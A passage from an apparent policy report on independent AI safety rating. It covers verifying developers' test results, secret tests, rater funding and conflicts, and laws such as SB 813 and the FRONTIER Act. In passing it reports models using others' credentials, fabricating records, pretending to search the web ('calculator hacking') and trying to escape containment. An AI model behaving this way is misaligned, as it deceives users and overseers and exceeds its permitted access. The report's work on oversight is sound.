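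The most useful corrections came from records already kept for another purpose, such as paying staff or billing for hospital care. The nearest equivalents in AI are the logs that evaluation software produces during a test and the records of how customers use a model. A rater who relies on a developer's summary is in a similar position to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in 2008, when it rated nursing homes using staffing levels the homes reported themselves. By 2018, CMS was using payroll records instead.

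### Repeat runs and spot checks

To repeat a test, a third party needs the model version, questions and settings the developer used. Public records usually omit some of these. The third party then reruns the test and compares the answers, allowing for chance. Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, reported that its model complied with 4% of 400 dangerous requests. If a repeat gave 6%, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a result of 10% would need an explanation.

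Repeating an evaluation exactly can expose a false number or an undisclosed setting, but it reproduces any fault in the test itself. The third party should therefore also vary the test, for example by rewording the questions or allowing more attempts. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible, so no rater can currently promise that a developer hasn't deceived its auditors.

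Repeating every test would cost too much, but random spot checks can deter misreporting more cheaply. If a developer misreports a share q of its results and a checker picks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a developer publishes 40 results.

| False results | Share (q) | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 40% |
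| 4 of 40 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

The true chances are slightly higher because a checker wouldn't pick the same result twice. With four false results and ten checks, the exact figure is 70%, not 65%. But the formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false result. If it does so only half the time, ten checks have about a 40% chance of catching the same developer.

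Spot checks work well against widespread misreporting but poorly against a developer that falsifies only its most important score. The checker should therefore test every result that could change a grade and a random sample of the rest. The developer must also commit to its results before it learns which ones the checker has picked, or it could correct just those.

### Fixed tests and secret ones

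Anybody can use a fixed public test to compare this year's models with last year's and check the scores, but developers can also train on the questions. According to Infobae, OpenAI considers fixed tests useful for comparing models and catching deterioration, but vulnerable to models that reason about how the tester will grade them. OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which are AI systems with a lot of computing power that search for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Developers can't easily train a model for an agent that adapts its questions to each model, but the results are difficult to compare because two models never face quite the same audit.

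Rotating secret tests are a compromise in which the tester writes a large pool of questions, uses some of them in each round and retires any that leak. To make scores comparable between rounds, the tester runs at least one older model on both the old and new questions. If that model scores 70 on the old questions and 60 on the new ones, the new set is about 10 points harder, so a new model's score of 65 on the new set corresponds to about 75 on the old one.

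Each of these links adds some error. If each link has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, four links in a row have a combined standard error of 4 points. After a few years, a rater might not be able to tell slow improvement from drift in the scale. The older model must also still be available, and the increase in difficulty for that model may vary across kinds of new questions.

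Test questions are also hard to keep secret. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models can collect every question Chatbot Arena sends to those models. A safety tester with the same kind of access would reveal its secret questions to the developer the first time it ran them, unless the developer agreed not to keep them or the tester could run the model elsewhere.

A rater can get some benefits of both designs by using public and secret questions of similar difficulty. If most models score about the same on both sets but one scores 95 on the public questions and 80 on the secret ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set. The rater can use the public scores for long-term comparison and give the secret ones more weight in the grade.

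### Signed statements and penalties

In a signed statement, a named executive vouches for the results. To be useful, the statement should confirm that the company has reported every required test, that the tested model is the one on sale (or explain any differences), and that the company has disclosed how many versions it tested. An investigator can then compare the statement with the test logs. A vague promise that the results are "accurate" would be much harder to enforce, as the hospital price rule showed.

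The signed statement deters lying only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. With a 65% chance of detection and California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation, the expected fine is $650,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about twice that in a day. Larger fines, personal liability or the loss of government contracts would make the statement a stronger deterrent.

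Penalties can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know, but preparing evidence for an outsider can uncover it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found the three incidents described earlier. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that it had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth incident. If the company had signed a statement in July that there were only three, the statement would have been honest but wrong.

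### Comparing results with what happens after release

The most direct way to check a safety result is to see whether the model behaves as the test suggested. To forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the model write the next reply, and counted how often it did. After release, they applied the same counting method to the model's real conversations.

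In the 13 cases where Challenging Prompts did no better than chance, this method got the direction of change right 12 times. Its estimates of frequency were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast that "calculator hacking", in which a model pretends to search the web when it is only doing arithmetic, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were not significantly better than assuming no change from the previous model. OpenAI's researchers tested their own company's method on its own data, but they published the failures.

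Outsiders can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about four when the judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, as an outside rater usually can't. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving agents than for other failures, because WildChat contains few long tasks with tools. Outside raters' estimates are therefore least reliable for the systems that can do the most on their own.

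Developers' own tests also miss some of the ways agents fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model built for long tasks. The company observed new kinds of failure that its existing tests hadn't captured, paused access and built new tests from those failures. A rater could ask whether a developer updates its tests after an incident like this, and place less confidence in the old scores if the developer doesn't.

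Raters should be careful when comparing incident counts. A popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one, and a company that looks harder will find more. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, but a company that searched none could also report finding no others. To compare companies fairly, raters need to know the number of incidents, how much the models were used, and how thoroughly each company looked.

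## Who pays the rater and who grants access

Many of these checks require things that only the developer has, such as test logs and unreleased models, and weeks of skilled work that somebody has to fund. A rater can therefore depend on the company it judges for both money and access. If the developer pays, as in an issuer-pays arrangement, the rater may be lenient to keep the contract. A rater that takes no money from the developer may still be lenient to keep its access.

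METR mostly avoids depending on AI companies for money, but it still depends on them for access. It takes no fees from them, but NPR reports that METR has disclosed two reasons to stay on good terms with them: it works with their unreleased models, and it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on their products.

### Why a paid rater may reveal little

A certifier that charges the companies it rates may earn more by publishing less about them. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri explained why in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In the unravelling example, the five developers' models would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Suppose each point customers expect a model to score is worth $1 million to its developer, and a single certifier can find out the true scores.

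If the certifier publishes the score of every developer that pays, it earns the most by charging $30 million. The top three developers will pay that fee, for a total of $90 million. Customers expect an average score of 20 from the two that don't pay, so certification is worth exactly $30 million to the developer that scored 50 and more to the two that scored higher.

Now suppose the certifier publishes only a list of the developers that paid. If customers assume that any unlisted model would score 10, all five developers will each pay $40 million to be listed, because customers will expect a listed model to score the average, 50. The certifier collects $200 million, but customers learn nothing from the list because every developer is on it.

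This result depends on the certifier having no competitors and on customers assuming the worst about anyone not on the list. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But every AI developer might want to buy a badge that reads "independently evaluated" with no findings attached.

Competition also allows ratings shopping, in which a company seeks several assessments and uses only the most favourable. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that shopping can inflate published ratings even if every rater is honest. Honest raters still make errors, and larger ones when the product is complicated. If raters' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points around the truth, a developer that commissions five ratings and publishes the highest gains about 2.3 points on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it gains about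 11.6. AI safety is closer to the second case, because changing the harness alone can change a result by tens of points.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) also models raters who lie. In the model, a rater inflates a grade when the fee it would otherwise lose exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Suppose an honest bad grade would lose the rater a $2 million fee, while getting caught inflating the grade would lose it $10 million in future business. The rater then profits from inflating if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. The model predicts more inflation in booms and when many customers take ratings at face value. It also predicts that two raters can serve customers worse than one, because an issuer unhappy with one rater's grade can go to the other.

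Reputation alone is unlikely to keep a paid AI rater honest, because AI revenue is growing quickly and customers can rarely trace a loss to an inflated safety grade.

### What happened to credit ratings

Investors used to pay for American bond ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. The economist Lawrence White suggests that photocopiers were one reason, because subscribers could pass copies to investors who hadn't paid. An AI rater that sells its grades to users would have the same problem, since a grade is even easier to copy than a printed ratings manual.

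The four-year gap lets researchers compare the two ways of paying. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares both agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fee was larger or the bond was weaker. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so this is fairly strong evidence that charging issuers raises ratings.

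Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating market until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch had a larger or smaller market share. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. All three agencies charged the issuers they rated, so the finding fits the theory that raters competing for the same clients become more lenient.

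Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were rising anyway.

A new competitor paid by investors, Egan-Jones, seems to have had the opposite effect. Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to its credit risk, perhaps because the comparison could now embarrass S&P. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, which may explain part of the change. Still, the study suggests that a few raters who don't depend on developers could improve the work of those who do.

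Investors may also prefer generous ratings if a downgrade would force them to sell a bond. But companies either repay their bonds or default, so researchers could compare the agencies' ratings with what happened. Catastrophic AI failures are too rare for a similar comparison, so a safety rater who rated every developer too generously might not be proved wrong for years.

### The auditors of Gujarat

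The most direct test of how to pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who sent their reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

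They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- A second team returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the second team's.

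Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had recorded many readings just below the limit, regardless of the plants' actual emissions.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audited plants under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

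Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with the largest cuts at the plants that polluted most. The effect was moderate, but the experiment changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits.

Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence than the credit rating studies. Its main weakness is that it tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some of the changes would be easier to copy in AI than others.

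| Part of the package | Could it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| Central pool and fixed fee | Yes, if developers must contribute and can't set the fee |
| Random assignment | Only among the few organisations qualified for each kind of test |
| Repeat measurements | Yes for tests with saved models and settings, but poorly for judgements about a company's culture or plans |
| Pay for accuracy | Only where a repeat test can show who was right |

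A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, Fathom's Andrew Freedman estimates in NPR's report, and far fewer can test for biological weapons risks. Even if only two were available, picking one at random would stop a developer from choosing the more lenient one.

Gujarat also had two advantages that a central pool wouldn't give AI auditing. Its auditors had a legal reason to be inside the plants, and its regulator could punish the worst polluters, which gave plants an incentive to respond to honest reports. An honest AI audit might change little if the developer could refuse the next one or if no regulator acted on the result.

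### Access that a developer can withdraw

A developer that dislikes a report can punish its author without cancelling a payment, by offering less time, a narrower assignment or no invitation at all. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies can almost dictate their terms.

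Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show the terms the company set for outside testers. Testers needed its written approval before they published research from the work. OpenAI treated the contract and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. It offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a paid assessor still has a reason to want the next contract.

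The effect on individual reports seems modest so far. In its account of reviewing OpenAI's gpt-oss models, METR (2025) disclosed one material edit made at OpenAI's request. METR removed a reference to changes between drafts of an OpenAI paper because the company considered the drafts confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions.

A more serious case followed the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also said that the risk of discouraging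 developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Even so, their case is the best evidence that fear of losing access affects what evaluators write, because they acknowledged it themselves about a specific report. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, evaluators have also told California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in private that they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in".

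### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies. By October, more than 200 people had signed it. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the access they received. Under its conditions, frontier companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Each company should also admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

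The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, announced the same day, would less easily meet the rule on other business. NPR reports that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A critical evaluation could therefore hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make.

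Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about the AI industry's influence on evaluation, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the evaluators' own rules are too weak. He says AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard, overlooks evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators.

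The last criticism is the hardest to answer with a disclosure form. If an evaluator declares a shareholding, readers can discount its report. But every evaluator that tests unreleased models wants to be invited back, so declaring that interest doesn't help readers identify which reports were softened.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outsiders work inside them, and then negotiated over what the outsiders could publish. The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

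On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the purpose is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and they are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

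| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers and whether anyone would notice |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Only staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
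| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Right to reply | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

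Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work with its competitors. METR has to keep the six evaluators apart from its other staff, including those on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but few colleagues can then check the team's judgement.

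METR's terms are the exception at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A rater should therefore give a favourable METR report more weight than a favourable SecureBio one, because Anthropic could have blocked the SecureBio report if it had been critical.

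thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the work of four evaluators at OpenAI. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) adds that the company can ask for publication delays.

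None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but several researchers told reporters that the programme falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

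A narrow assignment may let Apollo learn more about its four claims in four months than a general inspection would. But readers may wrongly treat "Apollo worked inside OpenAI" as a judgment on the whole company.

### Who could pay instead

No source of money is free of interests, but the interests differ, and so does the amount of testing each source could support.

| Who pays | Who might gain from leniency | Can it afford deep testing? | What tends to break |
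|---|---|---|---|
| The rated developer | The developer, and a rater who wants repeat work | Yes | Developers shop for lenient raters |
| A pool funded by developers | Developers as a group, if they control the pool | Yes, if contributions are compulsory | The largest contributors gain influence |
| Government | Officials who want domestic companies to succeed | Yes, if the budget lasts | Priorities change after an election |
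| Users | Customers who have already committed to a model | Rarely | Users share results without paying |
| Insurers | An insurer seeking premiums before any claims arrive | For risks it covers | Catastrophes are too rare to price and too large to cover |
| Philanthropy | Donors with investments in AI | Sometimes | Donors move on, and money alone doesn't buy access |

Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This is one of the largest paid arrangements, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government money to replace direct payment in the long term.

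Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund that frontier companies would pay into. No developer would then pay its own assessor directly. They cite the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

Suppose each developer contributes 0.1% of its revenue to the fund, nine developers earn $500 million a year each, and a tenth earns $50 billion. The fund would raise $54.5 million a year, about 36 times what the hypothetical rater described earlier spent on checking ten developers, but 92% of it would come from the largest developer. If contributions were voluntary, that developer's threat to leave would be as effective as a threat to cancel a contract. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, provided that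 someone other than the contributors chose the assessors.

Insurance would give the payer a reason to want accurate risk assessments. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that if developers had to buy liability insurance, insurers would put their own capital behind their assessments, so an insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would eventually lose money. The argument is persuasive for harms that happen often enough to price, such as faulty code that damages customers' systems. It is weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer can't lose more than its own capital.

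METR relies mainly on donations. Its funders include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

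Raters can also have ties to the companies they rate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Guidelight gave OpenAI its best overall marks for containing a model that tries to escape. Hedley has also campaigned against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, so a reader could suspect bias in either direction, but there is no evidence of either. Guidelight can better guard against bias by publishing enough of its reasoning for others to check the marks.

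### Whether close access is worth its price

Some of the most important evidence exists only inside the company. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, and OpenAI's complete transcripts emerged because investigators kept asking for them. Outsiders who refused all dealings with the two companies would not have had this evidence. Working closely with a company can also improve a test before anyone publishes the result. During the gpt-oss review, outside assessors' recommendations led OpenAI to change how it estimated the worst that someone could do with the model.

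There is also a case for paying raters. Testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists, and organisations that can't pay them will lose them to the developers. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies anyway. Excluding everyone with a past connection might leave only people who lack the expertise to do the testing.

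Assessors may also achieve more when organisations cooperate than when assessment is compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only to meet a legal requirement tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes.

The case against close ties between evaluators and AI companies is that the public can't see how those ties affect the reports. Readers of the Hugging Face report know that concern about future access influenced it only because METR and Redwood told them. A less candid evaluator could have made the same edits without saying so. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A company that can point to a friendly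 evaluator has a good answer to its critics.

An evaluator's dependence on the developer for money is easier to fix than its dependence for access, because a compulsory pool could pay the evaluator without giving the developer any say. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Standard terms could also fix the length of an evaluation in advance and require a developer that ended one early to explain why publicly. But the developer could still refuse the next evaluation unless evaluators had a legal right of entry.

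Until then, it would help to have separate organizations evaluate and rate developers. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo can gather evidence inside a company, and a rater that has its own funding and doesn't need access can assess it. The rater can then publish a bad grade without risking its funding or access. But it still sees only the evidence that the evaluator was willing and able to publish, so it should record who paid for each report, who could block it and what the developer redacted. Evaluators could help by announcing each assignment when it begins, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared.

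## Legal rules for raters and auditors

Legislators can regulate evaluators, auditors and raters, as well as give evaluators a right of entry. They can keep a register of practitioners, officially designate those who meet a standard, or require a licence to do the work. They can also ban conflicts of interest, require published methods, and decide who can sue over a bad report. California has chosen voluntary designation, while the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed assessors. Neither system is operating yet, so most of the evidence on such rules comes from finance.

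### California's voluntary designation

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside assessors officially recognised for their expertise in AI risk. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria, and write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

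Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company can build and release AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard may help the company a little, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest, and stay free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from that company at "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. OpenAI already applies a similar rule to its outside testers.

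Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding and governance. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so there may be none before 2029. These reports could help a rater decide how much to trust an IVO, but they don't have to include findings about any model. SB 813 also doesn't give IVOs the right to enter a company's premises or see its records.

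The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which checks are practical, but their employers will help write the criteria for their own assessors.

The original bill was much more ambitious, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. A later version gave the work to a new state commission, which the legislature also dropped. Without the presumption, developers have less reason to hire an IVO, though also less reason to look for a lenient one.

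The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It concerns AI auditors generally, not just those seeking the IVO designation. The version the Assembly passed in 2025 would have required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out certain audits, and let the public report misconduct to the agency. Later amendments may have changed those terms. The legislature at one point made SB 813 conditional on AB 1405 becoming law, but removed the condition before passing SB 813.

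SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who audits, on behalf of a third party, the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The Future of Life Institute grades companies from public documents and a survey, so it doesn't fit the definition and doesn't need a designation to continue grading them.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo assessment. Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July text remains the most detailed version.

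The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months, to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of models. Unlike a compliance auditor, it would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

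To get a licence, an applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the whole AI industry, not just from the developer it planned to assess. It would report its funding sources and how it earned revenue, and review its own staff and leaders for conflicts. It would also submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke the licence after finding that:

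- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- a change had compromised its independence
- its methods had become obsolete
- it had failed to meet its other duties under the Act
- a model it had verified didn't have acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make

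The last ground makes an IVO's survival depend on its accuracy, much as Gujarat's auditors earned more when a second team confirmed their readings. But an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable problem in each report. The Under Secretary can limit this by setting minimum requirements for assessments. The Under Secretary would also need to penalise padded reports as well as missed dangers.

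The IVO would have a legal right of access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to narrow security rules, and would have to describe any material limits on its access. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could comment on a draft, as OpenAI did on METR and Redwood's report, but it couldn't keep the final report from the government.

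The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, but raters couldn't. Raters also couldn't get the government's copy through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, a repeat check that most AI evaluations lack.

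The bill is weaker on payment and liability. It bans financial interests between compliance auditors and developers, and audit fees that depend on results. It leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary and lets each developer choose its own IVO. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Following its legal duties and the government's guidance would clear an IVO of such misconduct. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for each violation but sets no fine for IVOs, so an IVO's main penalty would be losing its licence.

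GAO would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to entry and threats to their independence. Congress could use those reports to detect a failing market before a disaster occurred.

### Credit ratings after 2010

The United States has had a registration system for credit rating agencies since 2006. Anybody can publish a credit rating without registering, but registration with the SEC brings official recognition. After agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened the rules. The SEC now examines each registered agency every year and publishes a summary. Agencies must disclose their methods and how well their past ratings predicted default, keep sales considerations out of their ratings, and review the earlier work of any analyst who leaves to join a company they rated.

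The reform doesn't seem to have made ratings more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after it. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors reacted less to downgrades. The paper concludes that agencies were protecting themselves against criticism and penalties. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the law's effects from those of the recovery after the crisis, but the result raises concerns about any rule that punishes a rater only for being too generous.

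Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue an agency if a bond's offering documents quoted its rating. The large agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed bonds to include ratings in those documents, so new public offerings of these bonds stalled. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and the SEC later extended that relief indefinitely. If only a few organisations can test AI models for biological weapons risks, they could likewise defeat a liability rule by refusing to run the tests.

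Since 2010, another SEC rule has required an issuer that hires one agency to rate a complex security to offer other registered agencies access to the same information. The SEC hoped that these agencies would publish unsolicited ratings and expose inflated ones, but they rarely have, probably because nobody pays for unsolicited ratings. AI raters might likewise leave a right of access unused unless someone funded their analysis.

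S&P, Moody's and Fitch still accounted for about 95% of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s, although smaller agencies had gained ground in some structured products. Registration has also removed some independent competition. In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones from rating asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency for at least 18 months, because it had misstated its experience in its application. The penalty was reasonable, but it restricted an agency that was paid by investors rather than issuers and whose entry seems to have improved S&P's ratings.

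Congress had also asked the SEC to study a system in which a board, not the issuer, would choose the rating agency for each complex security. The SEC studied the idea but never adopted it. The reform added much disclosure and supervision but left issuers to choose and pay their raters.

### Europe's rules for ESG raters

EU Regulation 2024/3005, which governs ESG ratings, is closer to the situation of most AI raters because it covers firms that grade companies from public information without being hired by them. Since 2 July 2026, commercial providers in the EU have generally needed authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), with a lighter temporary regime for small firms. Providers outside the EU can enter the market through separate routes.

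An ESG rater must publish its methods and data sources, and state whether a rating measures the financial risk to a company or the company's effect on the world, since investors often confuse the two. It must also keep its ratings separate from its other businesses, such as consulting. ESMA can fine a rater but can't interfere with its methods or the content of its ratings, a power that a regulator could use to protect a favoured company from a bad grade.

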